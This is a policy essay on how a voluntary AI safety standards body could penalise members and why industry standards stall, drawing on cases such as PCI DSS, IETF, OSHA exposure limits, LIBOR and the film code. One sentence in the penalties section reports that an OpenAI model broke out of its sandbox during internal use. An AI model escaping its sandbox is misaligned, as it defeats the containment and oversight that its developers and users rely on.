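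SAFA's members could agree not to rent computing power to any developer without a SAFA certificate. This could be a powerful penalty, since Google is a large cloud provider as well as a model developer. It would also resemble the dress manufacturers' boycott, because competitors would be cutting a rival off from something it needs. Google would face much less legal risk if it decided alone not to rent to an uncertified developer, although even a single company can face legal trouble if it has monopoly power. But then the penalty would depend on Google's willingness to turn away a customer, and the developer might find another cloud company.

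### Penalties left to an AI body without a statute

A voluntary AI body would still have some penalties it could use. The legal risk of using them would depend on the members' market power, what the rule restricted and how fairly the body applied it.

| Penalty | What the company could lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading results to other chief executives | Standing among its peers | Competitors may welcome the failure or learn trade secrets |
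| Refusing a certificate or publishing a failed test | Customers and reputation | Works only if buyers care and trust the test |
| Contractual fine | Money | The company can resist paying, or leave before the next one |
| Forfeiting a deposit | Money already handed over | Members have to agree to a large enough deposit |
| Suspending its vote or expelling it | Influence over future tests | It can keep selling, and the boycott risk rises if membership is essential |
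| Reporting it to the government | Possibly permission to export or sell | Depends on an agency with power and a reason to act |

Publishing accurate results is probably the legally safest of these options, because the body would give customers information and let each decide how to use it. This could put real pressure on developers if banks, hospitals and government departments each chose to buy only certified models. It would have less effect on a company's internal use of a model, which involves no outside buyer. OpenAI's model broke out of its sandbox during internal use.

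The best way to keep members from escaping penalties by leaving is to require a deposit. Each member would pay in advance and lose the money if it broke a rule or left to avoid a penalty, so the body would not have to collect from a company that had already left. In the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed $400 million. A smaller developer might be unable to afford that, so the body could scale the deposit to revenue.

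Existing consumer law could help the body enforce its tests. A company that publicly promises to follow the tests and then secretly ignores them may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against deceptive practices. The body could make such a case easier to bring by requiring every member to publish a specific promise, such as not to release a model before it has passed a named test. But the body could not make the commission bring a case, and a company could avoid the charge by openly withdrawing its promise before the release.

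## Why an adopted standard stays as it is

When a standards body can punish its members for failing a test, those members have a strong reason to spend money on passing it. That spending gives them a reason to keep the test. A standard can stay in force long after the facts have changed, even if every member is honest and wants AI to be safe.

### What a revision costs the members

Suppose a developer spends $30 million on safeguards, staff and computing power to pass a test of whether its models help with cyberattacks. Two years later, someone writes a better test that would cost the company another $20 million to pass. The company can avoid spending the $20 million by keeping the old test. The $30 million is a sunk cost, which the company can't recover under either test, so in strict economic terms it shouldn't affect the decision. But having already spent it may give the company an advantage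 under the old test, since a new competitor would still have to spend $30 million. The company could therefore believe that the new test is better and still vote to delay it for another year.

Costs like these delayed a change in payment-card security. The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for shops, banks and others that handle card data. The council had given them until the middle of 2016 to stop using two outdated kinds of encryption, SSL and early TLS. In December 2015 it postponed the deadline by two years, to June 2018, because big banks were struggling to make the change, according to The Register's *PCI Council says bye-bye to big bang standards upgrades* (2016).

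A stricter standard can also look like an admission of past fault. If a new test would have failed a model that a company is already selling, customers may ask why the company released it, and so may an injured person's lawyer in court. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces the legal risk by generally preventing a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence. But many courts don't apply the rule to improvements by someone other than the defendant, which could include a standards body. The rule also doesn't affect what customers or journalists conclude.

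This fear is hard to measure, and companies do sometimes admit mistakes. OpenAI admitted one when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, though that admission did not suggest that it had sold anything dangerous. Keeping quiet also has legal risks, since a plaintiff could use as evidence the minutes of a meeting where members discussed a flaw and did nothing about it.

A standards body can reduce both problems by applying a stricter test only to models released after a certain date. This gives companies time to prepare, and the body avoids directly declaring their older models unsafe. But people can go on using those models, including any that would have failed the new test.

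These costs could discourage an organisation from revising its rules. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, argues that an SRO could write rules faster and more expertly than a government agency, but that without outside pressure its best strategy is to produce one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He therefore proposes that a government supervisor set deadlines. SAFA, as planned, would have neither a supervisor nor a statute, so it would have even less reason to keep revising its rules.

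Thomas reasons from incentives and gives no example of an SRO that stopped in this way. Part of his article also counts against the argument. He expects members to support enforcement against their rivals, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. For the same reason, a company whose models did well on a stricter test might campaign for it. Whether it succeeded would depend on how many others had to agree.

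### How a voting rule can block a revision

A hypothetical committee of nine members decides how strict a safety test should be. Member 1 prefers strictness level 1, member 2 prefers level 2, and so on up to member 9. When someone proposes a change, each member votes for the current level or the proposed one, whichever is closer to the level it prefers. A change needs six votes to pass.

Six of nine is two-thirds, which is a realistic requirement. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits private organisations that write standards in the United States, gives an example of a consensus rule in which most committee members vote and at least two-thirds of those voting approve (ANSI, 2025).

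The committee needs six votes to change its standard. If the standard is at level 4, only five members want a stricter one. If it is at level 6, only five want a laxer one. At level 5, four members want a stricter standard and four want a laxer one. The committee therefore can't change any standard from level 4 to level 6. It could raise a standard at level 3, because six members prefer levels 4 to 9.

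Suppose that new dangers lead every member to want a standard two levels stricter than before. Their preferences now run from 3 to 11, and the stuck range becomes 6 to 8. If the standard was at 6, it stays there, even though five members vote to raise it and only four prefer to leave it alone. Under simple majority rule, the same five members could raise it to 7, the middle member's new preference.

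| Votes needed out of nine | Stuck range at first | Stuck range after preferences rise by 2 | What happens to a standard at 6 after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 only | 7 only | It rises to 7 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 | It stays at 6 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 9 | It stays at 6 |
| 9 | 1 to 9 | 3 to 11 | It stays at 6 |

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel developed this idea in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) to explain why the US Congress often fails to change a law even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The votes that matter most are the ones needed to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic in the Senate, or to override a president's veto, since both take more than a simple majority. Political scientists use the term "gridlock interval" for the range of policies that nobody can change. In the example, it runs between the members who prefer levels 4 and 6, whose votes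 decide whether a change gets the six votes it needs.

A lax standard can end up stricter than one that started out better. After preferences rise by 2, a standard at 5 is outside the stuck range, so the committee can raise it to 6 with six votes. It could reach 7 if the member who now prefers 6, and so is equally far from 5 and 7, votes yes. A standard already at 6 stays there. A fairly good test may therefore be harder to improve than a poor one.

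But requiring six votes doesn't block revision forever. If the danger keeps growing and preferences rise by a third level, six members will want something stricter than 6, and the standard will move. A standard that stays the same for decades therefore needs another explanation, such as the burden of changing it. Suppose switching to a new standard is as bad for each member as having a standard one level away from the one it wants. After preferences rise by two levels, none of the nine members would gain from moving from 6 to 7, so the standard would stay at 6 even under simple majority rule.

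Simple majority rule looks better in this example, but it would also make it easier for a few companies to loosen a standard. Requiring more votes guards against that but makes a bad standard easier to defend. At the NFPA meeting on plastic conduit, the steel companies needed nearly all of their 230 votes to defeat the proposal. If approval had required two-thirds of the vote, they could have blocked it with 32.

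### Letting someone else make the updates

The nine members would find it hard to keep a promise to update the standard whenever the danger changes. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) explains why, using a model in which a legislature needs more than a simple majority to pass laws, an agency carries them out, and the world changes unpredictably between two periods. The change moves results closer to what some legislators wanted all along, so those legislators have no reason to vote for the update, and they have enough votes to block it.

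Legislators can avoid this deadlock by agreeing, before anyone knows how conditions will change, to let the agency update the standard. They all dislike uncertainty, so they may accept an agency they don't fully agree with if it keeps results steady. Once the agency has this power, its critics can't gather enough votes to take it back, because the voting rule that blocked updates also applies to repeal.

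Callander and Krehbiel work out which agencies the legislature would trust. In the nine-member committee, the job might go to a technical director. The director's preferred level of protection, *a*, would have to satisfy

*r* − √((*r* − *s*)² + *γ*²/2) ≤ *a* ≤ *l* + √((*s* − *l*)² + *γ*²/2)

where *l* and *r* are the levels preferred by the two deciding members, *s* is the current standard and *γ* is the size of the possible change. The formula assumes that a member's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its preferred level, and that the danger is equally likely to rise or fall. With *l* = 4, *r* = 6, *s* = 5 and *γ* = 1, the committee would accept a director who preferred a level between about 4.8 and 5.2.

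AI models are more likely to become more dangerous than less. If everyone expects the danger to rise by one level, the same calculation gives a range of about 4.4 to 4.7. An unchanged test would then provide only as much protection as level 4 does now, which is exactly what one of the deciding members wants. That member would accept only a director who was somewhat laxer than the current standard. Appointing such a director would still give more protection than leaving the test unchanged.

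A standards body for AI could let its technical staff replace leaked questions, fix faulty ones and adjust pass marks within limits set by the board. Epoch AI and METR corrected their tests within months, probably in part because they didn't need a committee of developers to approve each correction. The difficult part for an industry body would be getting members to grant this power before they knew which of their models would fail the updated test.

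### What a sunset clause changes

Under a sunset clause, a standard lapses on a set date unless the body adopts it again. In the example, suppose preferences have risen to between 3 and 11, the standard at 6 is about to lapse, and having no standard counts as level 0. Any member can propose a draft, and a simple majority chooses between the drafts. The members then vote between the winning draft and having no standard, and the draft needs six votes to pass.

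The draft at 7 beats every other draft. It then wins the final vote eight to one, because only the member who prefers 3 is closer to 0 than to 7. The sunset clause therefore raises the standard from 6 to 7 without lowering the number of votes needed to adopt it.

The result depends heavily on who can make proposals. If only the chair could propose a draft and nobody could amend it, six members would accept anything up to level 11 to avoid having no standard. A chair who wanted a lax standard could propose 3, half the old level, and win unanimously. The approaching deadline would give the chair more power than before, because members could no longer keep the standard at 6 by rejecting the draft.

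A sunset clause can also backfire if some members would prefer to have no standard. Repealing the test would take six votes without the clause, but with it, four members could end the test by refusing to vote for any replacement. A developer might refuse if it expected its next model to fail every test that the other members would accept. Even members who wanted a test could threaten to let it lapse to get a weaker one, and they might misjudge how much the others would concede.

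A different default would reduce this risk. The body could decide that the pass mark rises by one level each year unless six members vote to stop it. In the example, the standard would go from 6 to 7, and the four members who preferred 6 would be too few to bring it back. This works for a numerical requirement, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse, but it can't produce a test for a danger that nobody had thought of when the body adopted the rule.

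### How commercial stakes slowed internet standards

Even people who want a new standard may disagree for a long time about what should be in it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that run the internet. In the late 1980s, its members were mostly academic and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private organisations grew from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, examined whether this change slowed agreement.

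An IETF committee, called a working group, can approve a draft only with "rough consensus", which in practice means the support of well over 51% of active participants. Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He estimated commercial interest in a group's work from the email addresses on its mailing list during the year before each draft arrived. He called the share from commercial domains the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

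Companies may have been drawn to difficult subjects, which would have taken longer anyway. Simcoe tested this by comparing standards with a second kind of IETF document, which contains useful information or experimental ideas. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so a company has much less to gain from blocking one. If commercial groups were slow only because their subjects were difficult, both kinds of document should have taken longer.

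At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), only the standards took longer as commercial participation in the working groups rose. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with documents that the IETF didn't endorse. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which gives an extra delay of 234 days, or about eight months. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

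The effect held up in several checks, though its size varied. When Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group, the estimate was 5.4 days per point. Correcting for the possibility that authors had moved controversial drafts out of the standards process to avoid a dispute raised it to 12.3 days. The effect was greatest for applications and other parts of the internet where companies were developing new products. It was weaker for the older underlying technology, where there was less left to dispute.

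The eight months is an increase in the gap between two kinds of document, so it somewhat overstates how much longer companies and researchers had to wait for a standard. When Simcoe looked only at standards, each point added 4.2 days, or about four months for a 30-point rise. Some delay is useful because proposals can improve while people argue. In his theoretical model, delay becomes excessive when companies gain from having their own technology chosen and cannot easily compensate the losers.

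Simcoe studied new compatibility standards rather than revisions to safety tests. A developer wouldn't earn royalties from a safety test that used its methods, but it would save money and might get its models to market sooner, so the choice of test would still favor some developers over others. If an AI standards body took the IETF's average of 774 days, or about 25 months, to agree on a test, that would be longer than SWE-bench Verified stayed useful.

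### Standards with dates for revision

Some industry-led bodies do revise their standards regularly. ANSI's rules cover standards on many subjects, and in February ANSI (2026) confirmed that the 2025 version of its rules was still in force without changes. Under the usual procedure, a standards developer must review each standard and revise or reaffirm it within five years of its approval. A developer that has not started by then must withdraw the standard or ask for more time, with a schedule for finishing the work. After ten years, ANSI's approval expires automatically. Standards on mature technology can be exempt from the five-year cycle, but not if they concern health or safety.

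Anyone whose interests a standard directly harms can ask ANSI to withdraw its approval, for example because the standard is contrary to the public interest. The developer then has 30 days to respond. People with a direct interest can also appeal against a developer's failure to act. The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable way to start a review of its Code of Practice. But anyone asking ANSI to withdraw approval has to prove the harm and usually pay a fee, so this is fairly weak protection for a member of the public.

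The bigger weakness is that reaffirming a standard unchanged restarts both time limits. In the nine-member example, the committee can't agree to replace 6 with 7, but eight members would vote to reaffirm 6 rather than have no standard. They could do this every five years indefinitely. ANSI's rules require someone to review the standard and eventually remove approval from a neglected one, but they don't make a divided committee improve it. Even when ANSI's approval expires, a law may continue to refer to the old text.

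The NFPA revises the National Electrical Code on a faster schedule, every three years. If a panel rejects a proposal for one edition, it has to consider the subject again if someone proposes it for the next. This helped plastic conduit, which steel companies kept out of the code in 1980 but the NFPA admitted, with restrictions, in 1984. Regular revision doesn't guarantee that a given rule will improve, because a technical change needs the support of two-thirds of the responsible panel. If the change fails, the old wording normally goes into the new edition. States also adopt editions separately, and some enforce an old one for years.

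PCI DSS once had fixed revision dates and then dropped them, which makes it a useful test of whether such dates matter. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the council that maintains the standard; Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* dates the founding to 2006. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) announced that new versions would appear every three years, with changes in between for critical problems. It said the cycle was partly meant to limit the number of changes so that companies would have time to comply.

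In 2016 the PCI Security Standards Council moved that year's update of PCI DSS, version 3.2, up to the spring. Its chief technology officer, Troy Leach, said in an interview the council published that PCI DSS was now a "mature standard" and would probably need small changes instead of complete updates. Nixu's *PCI DSS version 3.2 out* reports that the council abandoned the three-year cycle because it was too rigid to keep up with new technology and the industry's needs. After that, a council official said the council would decide "if and when" another revision was necessary.

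Nixu adds that version 4.0 was originally due in late 2016. It came out on 31 March 2022, after the PCI Security Standards Council had collected over 6,000 comments from more than 200 organisations over three years. The council kept the old version in force for another two years, and some of the new requirements did not become compulsory until March 2025. The council had wanted more flexibility to respond quickly, but the next full version took much longer than the old cycle would have allowed.

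This doesn't prove that the lack of a date caused the delay. The council may have been right that the standard needed fewer changes. It strengthened some requirements in version 3.2 and could still make urgent corrections. But the case is a warning for AI, where a standards body could easily give up fixed dates to move faster and then have nothing to make it finish a revision.

### Whether it helps to include those who bear the losses

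Fixed dates cannot fully explain regular revision, since CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline for their AI standards. The electrical code and PCI DSS also had influential participants who stood to lose money if the rules were too weak. Fire insurers helped create the electrical code in the 1890s because they had to pay when bad wiring burned down a building. The card brands founded the PCI council, and card fraud costs their partner banks money and makes customers less willing to use cards. The brands could benefit from stricter rules while shops paid much of the cost of complying.

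Leach said that when the council revised PCI DSS, it studied forensic reports on data breaches to see which attacks were succeeding. An AI standards body could similarly study the safety incidents that developers report to it.

Still, these are only a few cases, and for at least part of their history the electrical code and PCI DSS had both fixed review dates and the involvement of people who bear the losses, so the two effects are hard to separate. The delay in replacing SSL shows that the card brands' interest in preventing fraud did not always outweigh the cost of compliance. A better test would compare many standards from the same organisation, some with fixed review dates and some without, as Simcoe compared two kinds of document from the same working groups.

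Including people who bear the losses could change the result of a vote. On the nine-member committee, the five developers who wanted to raise the standard from 6 were one vote short of two-thirds. Suppose that the committee adds three members to represent hospitals, power companies and cyber insurers, and that all three want the strictest level, 11. A change now needs eight of twelve votes, which is exactly what the five developers and three new members have together.

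Three seats would be a modest change compared with the practice in other industries. ANSI's traditional rule for safety committees is that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats, which would leave the developers with at most four of the twelve instead of nine. But adding members would lead to a stricter test only if they wanted one. A hospital might prefer to get a useful new model a month earlier, and an insurer whose policies excluded damage caused by AI would have little reason to care how strict the test was.

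## Four standards that went decades without adequate revision

The electrical code and PCI DSS changed slowly, but some other standards stayed much the same for years or decades after the people responsible for them heard they were out of date. Examples include American limits on chemicals in workplace air, American audit rules, the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR, and the codes that Hollywood and the comics industry wrote for themselves.

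### Chemicals in workplace air

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to adopt existing federal and private standards without public hearings, so that workers would be protected quickly. In May 1971 OSHA adopted about 425 permissible exposure limits, which cap the amount of a chemical in workplace air, usually as an average over eight hours. About 400 of them came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) that the Labor Department already applied to government contractors, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014).

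ACGIH is a private professional society, despite its name. Its first members were public officials who dealt with workplace health. It updates its list every year. OSHA notes that ACGIH doesn't think anyone should turn the numbers into legal standards without also analyzing other factors, such as whether employers can afford to meet them.

OSHA's limits could not follow the annual updates automatically. OSHA copied most of its limits into its own tables, which the updates did not change. Its rule for construction sites instead named ACGIH's 1970 list. When a federal agency adopts a private standard by naming it (incorporation by reference), the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the adoption to the edition the government approved.

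This restriction is sensible because a regulation that automatically adopted every future edition would let a private committee change the law without any public official agreeing to it. The Supreme Court had objected to letting trade groups make law in the *Schechter* case. But the restriction also means that the legal text falls behind whenever the private body revises its standard. A law requiring developers to pass one of SAFA's tests would probably name a specific edition. If SAFA replaced that edition six months later, the law would still require the old one.

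*Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer 2013) discusses several ways for agencies to keep up with new editions of standards. An agency can issue a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless someone objects. It can also make an equivalency determination, in which it accepts compliance with a newer edition in place of the old one.

These methods would not have helped OSHA much, because the Act required it to justify every new limit. OSHA has to show that workers face a significant risk at the current limit and that the affected industries can achieve and afford a lower one. The Supreme Court established the first requirement in 1980, when it struck down OSHA's attempt to cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. The Court gave a one-in-1,000 chance of death as an example of a significant risk. By 1988 OSHA had issued standards for only 24 individual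 substances under this procedure, a pace at which 428 would have taken about 300 years.

In January 1989 OSHA issued a single rule for 428 substances. It lowered 212 exposure limits and added 164 for substances that had none. OSHA had discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms, and it estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. About 90% of the final limits matched ACGIH's latest recommendations.

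Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, both sued. The industry groups complained that OSHA had put too many chemicals into one rule with too little evidence for each. The unions argued that the limits were too weak and that OSHA should have made employers monitor the air. Together they challenged only 23 of the limits, but in July 1992, in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule.

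The court accepted that OSHA could cover many chemicals at once, as long as each limit had its own evidence. OSHA had cited no studies for its limit on vegetable oil mist. It had set the limit for vinyl bromide, which causes cancer, at a level where it still expected 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over their working lives. Some of its economic analysis was also poor. For perchloroethylene, a solvent used by dry cleaners, OSHA compared their compliance costs with the sales and profits of all "personal services", a category that included funeral homes, barbers and shoe repairers. This made the burden on dry cleaners look much smaller than it was.

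These criticisms were mostly fair, but meeting them for hundreds of chemicals was close to impossible. The judges readily believed that OSHA could not have analysed each substance in detail in the time it had allowed itself. They told it to ask Congress to amend the Act, which Congress has not done. The unions had won, but their victory left workers with the old limits and OSHA's usual case-by-case process. In October 1991, while the case was pending, Thomas Donahue of the AFL-CIO had told a Senate committee that this process was "frustrating and painfully slow", according to Multinational Monitor (1992).

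The government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. OSHA resumed enforcing the old limits on 23 March 1993, although it stated in *Air Contaminants* (1993) that it still considered many of them out of date. Some states that run their own workplace safety programmes kept the stricter limits.

OSHA tried again in 1995 on a much smaller scale. It picked 60 priority substances, cut the list to 20 and then to seven, studied those for several years, and issued no new limits. Exposure to some of the seven had fallen in the meantime, and others would have needed too much further analysis. The standards OSHA did issue between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and one took 19, according to *Workplace Safety and Health*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

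In October 2013 OSHA put its chemical exposure limits online next to stricter ones from other organisations, as ISHN's *OSHA focuses on outdated permissible exposure limits* reported. The legal limit for toluene, a common solvent, was 200 parts per million, while ACGIH recommended 20, according to EHS Today's *With new web resources OSHA acknowledges that its chemical exposure limits don't*. OSHA has replaced the 1971 limits for a few substances, such as lead and asbestos, through separate rules, but most still stand. It advises employers to consider using stricter ones.

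### How far companies shaped the chemical limits

The US Chamber of Commerce supported updating OSHA's limits in 2011, so business was not united against a change. When OSHA met companies and unions in 1996, almost everyone agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan. Similarly, the nine-member committee wants a stricter test but can't pass one.

An industry could also favour updating standards in general while fighting the limit on its own product. In 1996 consultants presented chromium companies with a strategy for challenging the science behind a stricter limit. According to a document published with *Selected science*, the strategy included obtaining the raw data from an unpublished, government-funded study "to forestall the [OSHA] rulemaking". OSHA did not tighten its chromium limit until 2006.

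Companies also appear to have influenced ACGIH's exposure limits. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, examined the published reasoning behind its 1986 list of just under 600 chemicals. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of the limits and was the only basis for 15. They could find written copies of far less than half of this material, and some of it had reached ACGIH by telephone. In the 1970s, Dow and DuPont employees on ACGIH's committee were primarily responsible for reviewing many of their own companies' products.

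Most of this came after 1968, so it can't explain the limits that OSHA copied. But companies had tried to influence the list before then. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a DuPont memo from September 1966 that called it particularly important to send ACGIH data where the company thought a limit was too low. In 1957 ACGIH raised its limit for lead from 0.15 to 0.20 milligrams per cubic metre, and a later review of the basis for that limit listed only three unpublished communications from industry.

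ACGIH had few alternatives, since companies held most of the data on their workers. In the 1980s its committee had only about $30,000 a year, most of which went on travel and hotels. Some of the company data may well have been sound, but outsiders could not check it.

In one case, the freeze protected workers from a laxer limit. ACGIH's limit for tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, was 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's top medical expert, wrote privately in 1967 that he would not expose a group of men to that level for any reason. In April 1968 ACGIH's committee nevertheless decided to raise the limit to 0.10, a day or two after a DuPont employee reported reassuring results. OSHA's limit stayed at 0.075 because it came from the older list. If OSHA had followed ACGIH's revisions, it would have adopted stricter limits for many chemicals but a laxer one for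 tetraethyl lead.

### The audit rules that were meant to be temporary

Until 2002, American accountants wrote the rules for auditing listed companies through their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress gave the job to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules. The board's money comes mainly from fees that listed companies and brokers must pay by law.

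The PCAOB needed standards before it had time to write any, so in April 2003 it adopted the institute's standards as they stood on April 16 and called them "interim". This was sensible, but the board set no date for them to lapse. Over the next two decades it replaced several important ones, including those on assessing risk and on the auditor's report, but many others stayed in force.

One of these covered confirmation, in which an auditor writes to a company's bank or customers to check that money in the accounts exists. The accountants had written it in the early 1990s, before email was common in business. The PCAOB asked for views on replacing it in April 2009 and published a draft in July 2010. Accounting firms objected that the draft was too prescriptive, and the board set it aside. It published another draft in December 2022 and adopted a final version in September 2023, which applied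 to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The first audits under the new rule came 16 years after the first consultation.

In the middle of that period, a fraud showed how badly paper confirmation could fail. In July 2012 Russell Wasendorf, who ran the futures broker Peregrine Financial, confessed that he had stolen customers' money for nearly 20 years. Letters meant for his bank went to a post office box he controlled, and he sent back forged replies. The fraud was discovered when the futures industry's self-regulatory organisation switched to electronic confirmation, and more than $200 million was missing. Peregrine was not a listed company, so a new PCAOB rule would not have caught Wasendorf. But the case gave the board a good reason to return to its draft, which it did not do for another ten years.

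Meanwhile, the accountants' institute had rewritten nearly all of its own auditing standards by the end of 2011, including the one on confirmation, for audits of private companies. Auditors of listed companies, whose failures had caused the scandals, still had to use the 2003 version. As with the chemical limits, the official copy stayed the same after the private author revised its text.

The accounting profession does not seem solely to blame for the delay. Accountants wrote the interim rules and objected to some replacements, but they never had a majority on the PCAOB. The PCAOB had other urgent work, such as new rules on companies' internal controls, and its leadership was unstable. The SEC replaced the entire board around the end of 2017 and removed its chairman in 2021. The PCAOB also had no deadline for replacing the old rules, so it could keep postponing work on any that caused no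 immediate crisis.

Erica Williams, who became chair in January 2022, made replacing the interim standards a priority. In May 2024 the board adopted new rules on auditors' general duties and on quality control inside audit firms. The quality-control rule was due to take effect in December 2025, but in August 2025 the board postponed it to 15 December 2026. Until then, audit firms could still run their quality control under rules that the profession had mostly written in the 1990s.

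The interim standard on illegal acts by audited companies is even older, dating from 1988, and also appears to be still in force. In June 2023 the PCAOB voted three to two to propose a much broader duty to look for lawbreaking, with both accountants on the board opposed. Companies and auditors complained that the change would be expensive and would turn auditors into lawyers, and the board had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

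Google's plan for FARO has a similar weakness, since it sets no date for common standards to replace the developers' own safety frameworks.

### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what banks paid to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade association, launched it in 1986. Lenders and traders around the world wrote it into mortgages, company loans and derivatives. By 2012 these contracts covered at least $300 trillion, according to Martin Wheatley's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), which the British government commissioned.

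Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. In 2008, for example, 16 banks answered for three-month dollar loans. The calculation left out the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. Until 1998 the BBA had asked for the rate at which a typical sound bank could borrow, but from then on it asked each bank for its own rate. It published every bank's answer the same day.

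This worked tolerably while banks regularly lent to one another. In August 2007, as losses on American mortgages spread, banks became reluctant to lend to one another for more than a few days, so many of their answers became guesses. A high guess could suggest that a bank was in trouble. In September 2007, Barclays' high answers led a Bloomberg columnist to ask what was going on at the bank. Its managers then told the staff who supplied the rates to lower them.

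Banks could also profit from LIBOR directly. If a bank is due to receive three months' interest at LIBOR on a $10 billion contract, an increase of 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000 to it. The averaging made it hard for one bank to move the rate far, but even a small move could be profitable on contracts of that size.

In November 2007, members of a Bank of England discussion group warned that LIBOR had been below the rates banks actually paid. On 11 April 2008, a Barclays employee told an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Barclays was not posting "an honest LIBOR". The *Wall Street Journal* published similar doubts five days later.

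The BBA responded by threatening to expel any bank that misreported, and it brought forward its annual review of the benchmark. The three-month dollar rate rose by about 0.17 percentage points in two days, which suggests some banks had been understating their costs and the threat worked, at least briefly. In June, Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, sent the governor of the Bank of England a list of proposed reforms, including steps to remove the incentive to misreport. The governor passed the list on to the BBA.

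The BBA completed its review late in 2008. It gave more responsibility to an oversight committee but did not change the question it asked banks. It also kept publishing each bank's answer the same day, which was one of the main reasons for banks to lie. Wheatley later found that the BBA could not credibly oversee LIBOR because it also lobbied for the banks that supplied the rates.

The BBA had a legitimate reason to be cautious, because any change to the definition could have moved money between the two sides of millions of contracts, and many users wanted continuity. Wheatley himself recommended reforming LIBOR rather than scrapping it. But this does not excuse the weak checks, because the BBA could have required banks to keep records, or had outsiders compare their answers with actual loans, without changing anyone's contract.

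Nobody else intervened. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated the banks but did not treat setting LIBOR as a regulated activity, and the Bank of England had no power over it.

The delay ended when British and American authorities penalised Barclays, which agreed on 27 June 2012 to pay them about £290 million. The FSA found that the bank's traders had made at least 257 requests for rates that suited them, starting in January 2005, well before the crisis. In his report that September, Wheatley recommended putting LIBOR under a regulator, giving it a new administrator, tying the banks' answers to real transactions and waiting three months before publishing each bank's answer. LIBOR became a regulated activity in April 2013, and a company owned by the exchange operator ICE took over from the BBA in February 2014.

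The new owner and regulator made LIBOR harder to rig but could not bring back the loans it was meant to measure. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the FSA's successor, said that the panel banks for one of the rates had made only 15 suitable transactions in all of 2016. The regulator decided to let LIBOR end, and the main dollar rates stopped in June 2023. Capture explains much of what went wrong before 2012, but not why LIBOR was still a poor measure in 2017, after the reforms.

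An AI standards body would repeat part of the BBA's mistake if it published safety scores that developers had produced themselves. A company might reasonably fear that honestly reporting a bad score would hurt it more than reporting overly optimistic scores would hurt its competitors.

### The film and comics codes

Hollywood's trade association adopted the Motion Picture Production Code in March 1930. Its main authors were Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a film trade paper, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest. Among many other things, the Code banned films about the drug trade and about sexual relationships between black and white people.

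The studios often ignored the code until 1934, when Catholic bishops organised a boycott of films they considered immoral. The association then set up an office under Joseph Breen to review scripts and finished films. Members agreed not to release a film without the office's seal of approval, and violations carried a $25,000 fine. The largest studios also owned most of the leading city cinemas, so a film without a seal had few good places to play.

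That penalty weakened after *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), an antitrust case that led the big studios to sell their cinemas. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's free speech protection covered films, which reduced the danger of government censorship. In 1953 United Artists, a member of the association, released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a seal. It made good money. That December the producer Samuel Goldwyn publicly asked the association to update the code.

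The association held out for another three years. In 1955 its office refused a seal to *The Man with the Golden Arm*, a film about a heroin addict. United Artists released it anyway and left the association. In December 1956, 26 years after adopting the code, the association rewrote it to allow films about drug addiction and relationships between races. It kept making concessions one subject at a time, often for a film already in production. In 1966 it adopted a short, general code, but MGM soon used a subsidiary to release *Blow-Up* without a seal. Age ratings replaced the code in November 1968.

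The film studios owned the Production Code, which was stricter than many of their producers wanted. They kept it because it protected them from boycotts and from state and city censors, who could cut or ban a film after the studio had paid for it. It probably also helped the big studios compete with independent producers, as long as the studios owned the cinemas. Once boycotts and censors were less of a threat and television was taking their audience, the code did the studios more harm than good.

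Comics publishers copied the arrangement in October 1954, after Senate hearings on whether comics led children to commit crimes. Their Comics Code Authority checked each issue before publication, and many wholesalers refused to carry a comic without its seal. The code banned vampires and werewolves, along with the words "horror" and "terror" in titles.

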